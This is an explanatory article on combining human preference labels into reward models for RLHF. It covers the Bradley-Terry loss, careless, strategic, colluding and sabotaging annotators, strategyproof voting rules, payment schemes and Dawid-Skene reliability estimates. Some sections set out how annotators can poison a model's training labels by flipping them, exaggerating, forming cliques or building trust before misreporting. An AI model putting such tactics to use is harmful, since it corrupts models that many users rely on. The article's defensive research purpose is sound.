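# Aggregating human feedback from strategic and adversarial annotators for reward modeling

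## How comparisons become a reward model, and how annotators can distort it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. A language model trained only to continue text has no particular tendency to be helpful, because that training does not distinguish the continuations people want from those they do not. The developer therefore pays annotators to compare pairs of answers. Annotators are far too slow to judge every answer the model produces during training, so the developer uses their comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers in their place. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores.

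Some annotators are careless, some want the model to share their opinions, and some coordinate with each other. Researchers have developed two families of methods to address these problems. Latent-annotator models infer each annotator's reliability from patterns of agreement. Incentive-compatible elicitation pays annotators under rules that give them a reason to report honestly. Both require some notion of a correct label, which is hard to define for many comparisons.

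### From a choice to a score

An annotator sees a prompt (the user's request) and two responses, and picks the better one, which may still be incorrect. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers commonly keep only the choice between the two responses for training. Data vendors handle most of this work and deliver labels in weekly batches. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000. AI models now supply much of the feedback that people once gave, though the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

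To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a score r, and the probability that an annotator prefers response 1 to response 2 is

P(1 over 2) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of zero means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means that response 1 wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap matters: adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing. In a reward model the scores come from a neural network, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to make this loss small, averaged over all comparisons:

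loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the network scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training makes a strong correction to close the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this method logistic regression on reward differences.

The formula has no place for the annotator's name. Developers pool everybody's comparisons into one dataset, and each label counts the same. Suppose that 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 70 prefer response 1. With d for the gap r1 − r2, the total loss is

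−70 ln σ(d) − 30 ln σ(−d),

which is smallest where σ(d) = 0.7. So d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The same gap would result if every annotator wavered and picked response 1 seven times in ten, or if 70 people were certain of one view and 30 certain of the opposite one. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, makes the general point that pooling does not recover a neutral "human preference". It yields one score, and what that score summarizes depends on who compared what and on the loss.

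The gap is also easy to change. If 10 of the 70 switch their labels, the split becomes 60 to 40 and the gap falls to about 0.41, less than half of what it was. If 21 switch, response 2 has the majority.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winner. That discards the 30 altogether, and nothing in the one remaining label keeps the gap from growing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained reward models both ways and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each of two datasets. In one dataset, MultiPref, on pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority votes gave its favored response an average probability of 0.79, against 0.67 for the model trained on every label. But neither method taught the models to recognize divisive pairs, where they favored one response about as strongly as they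 did on pairs where annotators agreed. The gap of 0.85 holds for a model that is free to fit each pair separately. A real reward model generalizes from a handful of labels per pair, and it can lose the minority's share even when every vote is in the data.

### Five sources of a wrong label

Random error does the least harm. An annotator misreads a response, clicks the wrong button, or finds the two nearly equal and answers differently on another day. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports an experiment in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Such annotators contradict their own earlier labels, but their mistakes have no consistent direction. Pooling labels corrects for these mistakes fairly well. If all 100 annotators prefer response 1 but each errs one time in ten, the expected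 reward gap is about 2.2, which is too small but still favors response 1.

Low effort does more harm because it often biases labels in one direction. An annotator who earns a fixed sum per comparison earns more per hour by reading less. If they click at random, their labels match other people's about half the time, and methods such as the one in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), which estimates annotators' competence together with the rewards, can use this as evidence of their competence. If they always pick the longer response, they appear to have a firm preference, and they agree with every other annotator who takes the same shortcut. Even diligent annotators are prone to this bias. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an annotator may favor a longer response because it appears more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong.

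An annotator may also want to steer the model. They might label recipes and arithmetic honestly but misreport on gun control, perhaps exaggerating their view to pull the pooled score further. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the pooled loss as an implicit voting rule, and voters who understand a rule can have reason to vote insincerely. In the data, such an annotator shows a high rate of agreement on most subjects and a consistent lean on one. Both this annotator and the one who skimps on reading are strategic annotators, meaning that they misreport to gain something, whether pay, leisure or a model they like better.

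Sabotage needs no such return. An adversarial annotator may submit any labels at all if they do damage, and the crudest way is to reverse every answer. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) sets out a version of the Bradley-Terry model with room for this. Annotator k reports the label that fits the shared scores with probability q, and the opposite label otherwise:

P_k(1 over 2) = q σ(d) + (1 − q) σ(−d).

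With q = 1 this is the ordinary model. With q = 0.5 the annotator chooses at random, whatever the gap. With q = 0 the annotator reverses every label, which is as informative as honest labeling if the developer knows to flip the labels, but that is hard to know. In a related model, where each annotator has a trust parameter that can be negative, changing the sign of every reward and every annotator's trust leaves the probability of the data unchanged. A developer can therefore identify two opposed groups from the labels, but not which group is reversing them. The usual solution is to assume that most annotators are honest. A subtler saboteur would mislabel only a few chosen comparisons, which is much harder to detect.

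The last source, honest disagreement, yields labels that are "wrong" only in that they differ from the majority's. It is very common. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in about 39% of them, after setting aside cases where the annotators had only slight preferences or saw a tie. The figure for their second dataset, HelpSteer2, was 24%. When they examined samples of these disagreements by hand, they traced more than three quarters to things like the length or complexity of a response or an ambiguous prompt. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Errors in a response played a part in only 14% of the sampled disagreements from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. Honest disagreement tends to be stable and to cluster,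 with the same people repeatedly siding with one another.

Annotators trying to steer the model also label consistently, and those who collude also form clusters. Suppose that 30 of 100 annotators like short answers, and that most pairs in their batch differ mainly in length. A model with one q per annotator will estimate q near zero for these 30, as it does for saboteurs. If they instead disagree with the majority only on political answers, they will look like people trying to steer the model. An honest minority and a group of manipulators can submit identical labels, even though only the honest minority's labels express what they think. No statistic computed from the labels alone can then separate the two groups.

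The first public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, which removed honest dissent along with bad labels. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method that allows the right label to differ between groups of annotators. In its simulations, traditional models could make good annotators look poor when the groups actually disagreed. NUTMEG did better, but it also had trouble telling disagreement from spam on items that few members of the minority group had labeled.

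### What a right label would be

How much of this matters depends on why the developer asked for people's feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to settle, give evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as a representative body whose decision counts because of who made it. Projects use annotators differently. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from 2022, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by whether the applicants agreed with them at least 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

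The split of 70 to 30 means something different in each case. If annotators extend the designers' judgment, the right label is whatever the designers would have picked, so the 70 are wrong if the designers would have picked response 2. If the question is which response states the correct dose of a medicine, there is also a right label, and the majority is good evidence for it. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 100 annotators would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times. The 30 are then mistaken, and a gap of 0.85 understates how sure the developer should be.

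In the authority role, annotators decide the matter themselves, so they have no prior fact to get right. The remaining question is whether the rule for combining their votes is fair. Reliability, the tendency to report the label assumed correct in the model, has no clear meaning in this role.

Some evidence causes the same problem. Developers often want to learn what a population prefers. An annotator who answers "would most people find this offensive?" can be right or wrong, but a sincere annotator who gives their own view as part of a representative sample cannot be wrong. If the sample splits 70 to 30, that split is the finding, and removing the 30 would falsify it. Coyne advises developers not to check annotators' answers against each other or against the designers' own when the aim is to learn a population's preferences or to defer to its authority. So reliability is well defined for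 extension and for evidence about facts, and beyond that only in special cases. A developer who weights annotators by agreement has assumed what their labels represent before collecting any, and developers seldom explain that assumption in their instructions. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but their instructions didn't specify by whose standard. Coyne suspects that such vagueness explains part of the low agreement in the field. If so, some apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

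### When honesty pays

Sincerity is a matter of incentives, and the theory of incentives needs two ideas from economics and statistics.

The first is Nash equilibrium with private information. Each annotator knows their own judgment but not the others', and follows a rule for turning it into a report. The rules form an equilibrium if no annotator, given their own judgment, expects to gain by changing their report while the others keep to their rules. For example, suppose two annotators each earn a dollar if their labels match. If each thinks the other probably shares their preference, whichever it is, then honest reporting is a truthful equilibrium. Always picking the response on the left is also an equilibrium, and although it is uninformative, both annotators earn the dollar every time.

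A strategyproof rule gives a stronger guarantee that no single annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Auction designers measure how far a rule falls short of this by its regret, which An and Du define as the most a participant could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay fixed. Strategyproofness requires zero regret for every possible set of reports, whereas a truthful equilibrium requires only that honest annotators expect no gain from lying when the others are honest, a condition that a clique can break.

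The second idea is the proper scoring rule, a payment for a forecast that is highest on average when the forecaster states their true probability. The logarithmic score pays ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An annotator who is 70% confident that a colleague will prefer response 1 earns −0.61 on average by stating 0.7 and −0.76 by overstating it as 0.9 (a real scheme would add a constant to keep payments positive). The Brier score instead charges the squared error of the forecast, which averages 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.25 for stating 0.9. If the payment were p itself, the annotator would earn the most on average by claiming certainty.

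The reward-model loss is itself a logarithmic score, applied to the model's forecast of each label. Lambert stresses that maximizing the average log-probability of the labels is not the same as maximizing their average probability. In the example of the 100 annotators, the first gives a forecast of 0.7, while the second would push the model towards certainty that response 1 wins. A scoring rule also needs an outcome to score against. The reward model's forecasts can be scored against the labels, but when annotators judge which of two poems is nicer, their answers can only be scored against other people's reports.

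A developer can intervene before or after annotators submit their labels. Statistical methods work on the submitted labels. They can run on old data and require no contract changes, but because they use only the labels, they can still confuse dissent with manipulation. Incentives influence how annotators label in the first place. As Rawat puts it, developers elicit feedback through a mechanism rather than passively observe it. The terms of that mechanism determine which preferences developers see. A good payment rule can make it worthwhile for annotators to read both responses, but it will sway someone who wants to steer the model only if they value the money more than the influence. It won't deter a saboteur who doesn't care about the pay. An and Du list the joint design of incentives, sampling and aggregation as an open problem.

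## Annotators who want to steer the model, and what it costs to remove their incentive

Suppose three annotators, Ana, Ben and Cleo, score how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideal scores are 2, 3 and 7, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal. If the developer takes the mean, honest reports give 4. Cleo can raise this to 5 by reporting 10. Ana can respond by reporting 0, and Ben, who wants 3, also has to report 0 to offset Cleo. The mean is now about 3.3, and none of them can bring it closer to their ideal by changing only their own report. Cleo is worse off than if all three had been honest, and the developer no longer learns anyone's ideal score.

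Under the median, honest reports give 3, and nobody gains by misreporting. Cleo gets 3 whether she reports 4, 7 or 10, and a report below 3 would move the result further from her ideal. Ana can't lower the result either, because any report below 3 leaves Ben's in the middle.

The median and the mean differ in the results an annotator can reach. With the others' reports fixed at 2 and 3, Cleo can move the median anywhere between 2 and 3, and an honest report gives her 3, the result she prefers in that range. She can move the mean anywhere between 1.7 and 5, but an honest report gives her 4, though she would prefer 5. A rule is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always gets an annotator their favorite of the results within reach, and the others' reports alone determine which results those are. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz,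 Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle, which dates from 1990, to AI training.

The median has two weaknesses. It ignores how far Cleo's ideal is from the others', so the result would be the same whether she wanted 3.5 or 10. Also, any two annotators who report the same score set the result. In this example no pair has a shared reason to do so, since Ben already has his ideal and Ana and Cleo want to move the result in opposite directions. More generally, on a single scale where everyone prefers results nearer their own ideal, the median is group-strategyproof, meaning that no group can misreport to the benefit of all its members. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) attributes this result to the economist Hervé Moulin. But Cleo can still move the median to 7 by paying Ana to report 7 or by taking over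 Ana's account.

### Exaggeration with nothing but choices

Annotators can exaggerate their preferences in comparisons, even though they can only pick one response or the other. The Bradley-Terry model infers strength of preference from consistency, so an annotator who would honestly waver between two responses can pick the same one every time and appear to prefer it much more strongly.

Wojtowicz and colleagues work out what this achieves. They describe a pair of responses by the difference in their features (length, politeness and so on), written α, and an annotator by a list of weights on those features, written θ. Multiplying the two feature by feature and adding up gives the annotator's preference gap, α·θ. They then summarize a trained model in a single vector, its impact:

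ψ = average over queries of α × (P − ½),

where P is the probability that the model gives the first response. An annotator's welfare, compared with a coin toss on every query, is simply θ·ψ.

With pooled training, the model's impact is the average of the impacts that each annotator's reported preferences would produce alone, provided that the mix of queries is the same in training and in use and that who labels a query does not depend on the query. It is as if the model answered each query by picking an annotator at random and copying their choice. Each annotator therefore adds a separate term to the average. They can always make that term better for themselves by reporting the same preferences more intensely, so there is no best report.

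Annotators who care least gain the most influence by exaggerating. An annotator's pull on a single query is the distance between their choice frequency and one half. With a gap of 1, an honest annotator picks their favorite 73% of the time, and picking it every time raises their pull from 0.23 to 0.5. With a gap of 0.1, the honest frequency is 52.5%, and exaggerating raises the pull twentyfold, from 0.025 to 0.5. With a gap of 4, exaggerating adds almost nothing.

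This is hard to call lying, because the instructions ask for the better response, and an annotator who thinks carefully and picks the same one every time is following them. If all annotators do this, pooled training becomes strategyproof, because nobody can exaggerate any further. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove this, and show that the departure from the strategyproof result shrinks exponentially as annotators become more decisive. But the developer then loses information about how strong each preference is, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

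The averaging result also assumes that the deployed model varies its answers about as much as the annotators varied their choices. A language model trained hard to maximize its reward would give the higher-scoring response nearly every time. Exaggeration would then matter mostly when annotators are almost evenly split, because it could change which response the model gives.

### Voting on each query, or drawing an annotator at random

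The same framework yields rules that are strategyproof from the start. In one family, the developer estimates each annotator's weights, works out which response the annotator would pick on each query, and counts only that pick as their vote. The developer can combine the votes by majority, by vote share or in other ways, as long as an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely to be chosen and a unanimous vote always wins. Voting honestly on every query is best for an annotator because their welfare is a sum over queries and they control only their own vote on each.

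A random dictatorship draws one annotator, with probabilities fixed in advance, and follows that person's preferences. On average, each response is chosen in proportion to its support. If 70 annotators prefer response 1 and 30 prefer response 2, the model gives response 2 in 30% of cases. Under majority voting it never would, so an honest minority does much better with a random dictatorship. The developer doesn't have to run a lottery or keep a separate model for every annotator, because Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single set of model parameters can give every annotator the same expected welfare as the lottery, exactly or to any desired precision.

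The guarantee requires that the developer fix the probabilities before seeing any labels. If annotators who agree with the others get more weight, an annotator can gain influence by misreporting to match them. A developer who weights votes by reliability estimated from the labels therefore gives up strategyproofness, even if the estimates are good.

Random dictatorship can also lose a lot of welfare because it ignores how much people care. Suppose one of ten annotators would gain 10 from response A over response B, while the other nine would each gain 1 from B over A. Always giving A yields a total of 0.5 more than a coin toss. Drawing an annotator at random gives B 90% of the time, which yields 0.4 less than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare.

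Random dictatorship did better than that when they fitted preferences to people's actual choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, the last from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. It lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare in all four. In the kidney and food data, people mostly disagreed about how much things mattered rather than which way to decide. These figures measure the welfare lost by using a strategyproof rule when people are honest, not how much manipulation the rule would prevent.

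Under random dictatorship, pooled training and even the rule that maximizes total welfare, some annotators in Community Alignment still fared worse than under a coin toss. A developer can guarantee every annotator a minimum level of welfare, but average welfare falls as the minimum rises. If the minimum depends on reported preferences, annotators may have a new reason to misreport them.

### The price of a guarantee

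Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reach a much bleaker conclusion about strategyproof rules. They too describe annotators by weights on features, and they assume each annotator wants the final model to follow that annotator's own preferences.

A small example shows how an annotator can gain by mislabeling under existing methods. Ana cares only about how many examples a response contains, and Ben only about warnings. Response A offers half a unit of each, and response B offers three quarters of a unit of examples and no warnings. A method that maximizes total reward picks A, whose total is 1 against B's 0.75, and Ana gets 0.5. If Ana instead labels as though she disliked warnings as much as she likes examples, A's apparent total falls to 0.5, the method picks B, and Ana gets 0.75. The same trick works against MaxMin-RLHF,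 a method meant to protect the worst-off annotator.

One annotator can do far more damage than this. Suppose that 100 annotators each put a weight of 0.1 on accuracy, and that the method allows weights of up to 10. Another annotator slightly prefers an inaccurate response that happens to be full of emoji, and reports a weight of 10 on emoji, although nobody cares about them. That weight equals the other 100 annotators' combined weight on accuracy, so the inaccurate response wins if it has slightly more emoji than the accurate one has accuracy, and nearly all the welfare is lost. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that such losses can be almost arbitrarily large. But their construction needs honest annotators whose preferences are so mild that one person's maximum weight can override them all. If each of the 100 had put a weight of 1 on accuracy, the misreport would have failed.

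Their central result is that every strategyproof method has a serious flaw of its own. It builds on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. Under that theorem, if voters may rank the candidates in any order, at least three candidates can win, and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, then a single voter decides every election.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem by treating responses as candidates and giving each response its own feature. Weights on these features can express any ranking, so a strategyproof training method would amount to a strategyproof voting rule. By the theorem, it must either follow one fixed annotator or always choose from one fixed pair of responses. If it follows one annotator, it can pick a response worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, even when their second choice is worth almost 1 to all k annotators. A method limited to a fixed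 pair can be left choosing between two responses that nobody wants.

Adding chance does not help much. A later version of the theorem allows lotteries, but only over rules of these two kinds. Suppose 100 annotators each have a different favorite response, worth 1 to that annotator and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Choosing the shared response would give a total of 99. A random dictatorship always picks somebody's favorite, for a total of about 1. A lottery over fixed pairs rarely draws a pair that includes the shared response if there are enough responses.

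So with k annotators, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the optimal welfare in the worst case, however much data the developer collects. That is 10% with 10 annotators and 0.1% with 1,000. The worst case assumes the least favorable preferences, and the data of Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that a strategyproof method can do much better with real ones.

The two papers also model the choice differently. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to voting on each query, because each query offers only two responses and majority vote is strategyproof with two candidates. A language model that writes freely chooses among enormously many responses, many of which could be compromises that nobody ranks first, so strategyproofness for pairs may not extend to that choice.

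### The pessimistic median

To do better than 1/k, a developer has to restrict the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues do so with an algorithm called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), which brings the median back in a setting with many features. It has five steps:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each annotator's labels, in the usual way. Here a reward model is just a list of weights, one per feature.
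2. Around each list, mark out the region of weights that the annotator's labels do not rule out. More labels make the region smaller.
3. Pick one list from each region and take the median feature by feature. Collect every median that some such choice could produce.
4. Score each way the model might behave by the lowest reward it would earn under any of these medians. This is the pessimistic part.
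5. Choose the behavior with the highest such score.

The algorithm relies on three assumptions. Rewards must be linear in features the developer knows. The model must be able to set each feature independently of the others, so that the achievable combinations fill a box (a hyperrectangle). Every annotator's comparisons must cover all the features well enough to estimate their weights.

The guarantee against misreporting depends mostly on the box assumption, which lets each feature vary independently of the others. The best behavior then pushes each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so each feature is decided by a yes-or-no vote, and with perfect estimates no annotator can gain by misreporting. The box is also the least realistic assumption, because a response can't be both very short and very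 thorough. If the model must trade one feature for another, an annotator may be able to influence the trade by misreporting a weight.

With finite data the guarantee is approximate. An annotator's gain from misreporting is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

C × κ × √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, n the number of labels per annotator, and C a constant. The factor κ is large when an annotator's comparisons say little about some feature. Annotators can't influence it, because it depends on which pairs they see and not on how they label them. Four times as many labels halve the bound. The small remaining incentive comes from estimation error: noise could flip the sign of a mild preference, so an annotator may exaggerate it to be safe. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this kind of exaggeration does not weaken their guarantee for total welfare.

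That guarantee limits the loss of welfare to the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly as √(d/k) as annotators join, while the second grows as k√(d/n). Doubling the number of annotators without increasing the second term therefore takes four times as many labels from each, or eight times as many in total. The second term keeps its factor of k even when all annotators want the same thing.

The first term raises a problem for minorities because it relies on the median of the annotators' weights approaching their mean in a large pool. The proof in the March 2025 preprint treats the weights as independent draws from one distribution, which is not enough to ensure this if the distribution is lopsided. Suppose that 70% of annotators put a weight of −1 on some feature and 30% put a weight of 5 on it. The mean is 0.8 and the median is −1, and adding more annotators from the same distribution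 would not close the gap. The algorithm would minimize a feature that, on balance, people want. The 30% lose because the algorithm disregards how much they care, even though it counts their votes in full and doesn't treat them as unreliable.

### What a group can do

The guarantees of Kleine Buening and colleagues apply only when a single annotator misreports and everyone else's labels stay fixed. A coalition of annotators can still succeed in at least two ways.

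One way to steer the median is to form a large enough clique. With perfect estimates and a pool of 100, a clique of 51 sets the median on every feature, while a clique of 30 needs 21 of the other 70 annotators on its side. Thirty honest annotators with the same opinion would have just as much power, so a clique gains nothing by coordinating on a single feature. The median also limits what a small clique can achieve, whereas under a mean each member can add to the distortion, up to the limit of the scale.

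The other way is to trade votes across features. Suppose a model can set each of two features anywhere from −1 to 1, and Ana, Ben and Cleo have the weights below.

| Annotator | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Welfare if all are honest | Welfare if Ana and Ben trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | −1 | −4 | 4 |
| Ben | −1 | 5 | −4 | 4 |
| Cleo | −9 | −9 | 18 | −18 |

If all are honest, the median weight on each feature is −1, and the model sets both features to −1. Ana and Ben then agree to each report a weight of 5 on both features. Both medians become 5, the model sets both features to 1, and Ana and Ben each gain 8, while Cleo loses 36. The median is safe from groups on a single scale, but not with two features. Annotators can similarly trade votes under random dictatorship and under majority voting on each query, giving up queries they barely care about for queries that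 matter to them.

Strategyproofness still offers some protection here. If Ben keeps his side of the deal, Ana gets 6 instead of 4 by breaking hers and reporting honestly on feature 2. Ben has the same incentive, so the deal may well collapse if neither can see the other's labels. A clique therefore needs some way to enforce its agreements, such as shared screens or an employer who pays for results, though one person who controls several accounts does not.

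### Charging for influence

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply if the developer can charge annotators. In the classic scheme, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, annotators report what each outcome is worth to them. The developer then picks the outcome with the highest total and charges each annotator for the loss their presence causes the others. Unlike payments for agreement with peers, these charges depend on how an annotator changes the outcome.

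Suppose that response 1 is worth $5 to Cleo, and response 2 is worth $2 each to Ana and Ben. Response 1 wins by 5 to 4, and Cleo pays $4, which is what the others lose. She would pay the same if she claimed $100. Ana could change the result by claiming $4, but then she would have to pay $3 (Cleo's 5 minus Ben's 2) for something worth $2 to her. Each annotator does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. Because the result also reflects how much people care, a minority with strong preferences can win, as Cleo does here.

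The scheme is very weak against collusion, though. If Ana and Ben each claim $10, response 2 wins by 20 to 5. It would still have won by 10 to 5 without Ana, so she pays nothing, and the same is true of Ben. Together they override Cleo for free, but either of them would have lost money doing so alone.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, introduce charges for annotators into preference training. Their annotators report a probability for each answer, as a measure of how much they like it, instead of picking one. The developer pools these probabilities, for instance by taking the ordinary or the geometric average. Without charges, both averages are easy to manipulate. If Ben gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and Ana honestly gives it 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.7 and the geometric average, rescaled so that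 the probabilities sum to 1, is 0.75. By reporting 0.1 instead, Ana can bring either average to exactly 0.5, her true preference.

Park and colleagues assume that annotators lose utility as the pooled opinion moves away from their own, and that annotators weigh this loss against a cost the developer imposes. With suitable costs, annotators do best by reporting honestly, and the pooled opinion maximizes total welfare. Sun and colleagues (2024) designed payments for fine-tuning with several reward models. Kleine Buening and colleagues say this line of work often extends the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) approach, and they consider payments impractical in many real applications.

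These schemes require annotators' concern for the model's behavior to be convertible into money, and the developer must know the form of that conversion. The developer must also be able to collect the charges, which in practice would probably be deducted from annotators' pay and so could not easily exceed it. Someone who wants a popular model to recommend their product may value that far more than a day's wages. The charges also cover only the harm to other annotators, not the losses of the millions of users whom a biased model may harm. Where the VCG formula sets the charges, the developer must also rule out coordinated claims by some other means.

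### Earning influence over time

Hao and Duan use influence itself as the reward. In a 2024 paper and a longer one from 2026, they study annotators who label repeatedly and want their opinions to carry weight in the long run, which gives them reason to exaggerate. Hao and Duan cite the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who may overstate the chance of rain to have more effect on a platform's combined forecast.

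Hao and Duan's main example is a navigation service. In each round, annotators see questions such as whether a route is congested between 5:20 and 5:40 pm, each with two possible answers, and report the probability that the first is right. The platform takes a weighted average of their reports, starting with equal weights, and fine-tunes its language model on the result. It later learns the truth from road sensors and adjusts each annotator's weight according to their accuracy. Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is then optimal.

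They also prove that the platform's regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Regret here means the accumulated loss compared with relying on the most accurate annotator, whereas auction designers use the word for the gain from misreporting. It is on the order of 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000 rounds, so the average loss per round falls from about 0.1 to 0.01. With the median, the average loss does not shrink to zero, because the median does not give full weight to the most accurate annotator even when everyone is honest. The average loss also persists when annotators are strategic and the platform infers their weights from the labels without any check against the truth. The new method still works if only one annotator responds in each round, and it tolerates a limited amount of error in the checks.

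The method requires no payments, but the platform must be able to observe the right answer, even if only after a delay. Members of a clique therefore cannot raise one another's weight by agreeing, and on questions of fact, a lone annotator who is right gains weight over a mistaken majority. But Hao and Duan note that such checks are not available for generic crowdsourcing tasks. A sensor cannot check answers to questions of taste or politics, where annotators are most likely to want to steer the model.

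The proof also depends on what annotators want. Hao and Duan assume they value lasting influence or the pay that comes with it. An annotator who wants influence only to change a particular answer could instead label honestly for months to build up weight, then misreport on the few questions that matter to them. The platform would reduce their weight once it learned the truth, but it would already have trained the model on those labels.

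## Estimating annotator reliability from agreement

A developer who doesn't know the right answers can learn about annotators' reliability by comparing their labels. An annotator who usually agrees with careful colleagues is probably careful too. This reasoning is circular, because the developer doesn't know which colleagues are careful. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate the right labels and the annotators' error rates together, and most latent-annotator models still follow their approach.

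In the Dawid-Skene model, every item has one correct label, which nobody observes. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table giving the probability of each report for each correct label. If annotators may choose response 1, response 2 or a tie, the table has nine entries, and it can describe habits as well as overall accuracy. For example, an annotator who is reluctant to choose will often report a tie when one response is better. The model also assumes that, given the correct label, one annotator's report gives no further information about another's, so any agreement beyond chance comes from the correct label.

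*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes several simpler versions of the confusion-matrix model. The simplest, the one-coin model, replaces the matrix with a single number p, the probability that the annotator reports the right label.

### One round with three annotators

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo label the same eight pairs of responses, and each response in a pair is equally likely to be the better one. All three agree on four pairs. Ana and Ben outvote Cleo on two pairs, Ben and Cleo outvote Ana on one, and Ana and Cleo outvote Ben on one. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess, such as an accuracy of 0.7 for each annotator, and alternates between two steps.

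The expectation step estimates the right labels from the accuracies. If all three pick response 1, they are either all right or all wrong, so the probability that response 1 is better is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93.

If two pick response 1 and the third picks response 2, the same calculation gives 0.70.

The maximization step estimates the accuracies from these probabilities. An annotator's new accuracy is the average probability that their labels were right. Ana was in the majority on seven pairs and in the minority on one, so hers is

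(4 × 0.93 + 3 × 0.70 + 1 × 0.30) / 8 ≈ 0.76.

Ben's accuracy is the same, and Cleo's is about 0.71. That completes one round.

In the next expectation step the three votes no longer count equally. To find the weight of each, compare how probable the reports are if response 1 is better with how probable they are if response 2 is better. An annotator of accuracy p who picked response 1 multiplies this ratio by p/(1 − p), and one who picked response 2 divides it by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

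log-odds that response 1 is better = (sum of ln(p/(1 − p)) over annotators who picked 1) − (the same sum over annotators who picked 2).

The best way to combine the labels is a weighted vote that gives an annotator of accuracy p the weight ln(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 0 at an accuracy of 0.5, about 0.85 at 0.7 and about 2.2 at 0.9, so one annotator at 0.9 outvotes two at 0.7. At an accuracy of 0.1 the weight is about −2.2, so the label is strong evidence for the response the annotator rejected.

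The table shows how the estimates in the example change as the algorithm repeats the two steps.

| Pattern of votes | Pairs | Probability that the majority is right, first round | Second round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 4 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ana and Ben against Cleo | 2 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Cleo with Ana or Ben, against the other | 2 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

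The accuracies converge to about 0.85 for Ana and Ben and 0.68 for Cleo. The majority still wins on every pair, but a developer can now see that two of the four divided votes are much less certain than the other two.

### What identifies the model

The same answer follows from the agreement rates alone, which makes it easier to see what the method relies on. Ana and Ben agree on 75% of pairs, and each agrees with Cleo on 62.5%. Write x for 2p − 1, which is 0 for an annotator who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. If errors are independent, twice the agreement rate of two annotators minus 1 equals the product of their x values. So

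x_Ana × x_Ben = 0.5, x_Ana × x_Cleo = 0.25, x_Ben × x_Cleo = 0.25.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives x_Ana² = 0.5, so x_Ana is 0.71 and Ana's accuracy is 0.85. Two annotators would give only one equation for two unknowns. With three, the model is identifiable as long as none of them guesses at random, since a guesser's x is 0, which reduces two of the equations to 0 = 0. Ibrahim and colleagues report a similar result for full confusion matrices, where three annotators suffice if they label enough items in common and their reports carry enough information about every label.

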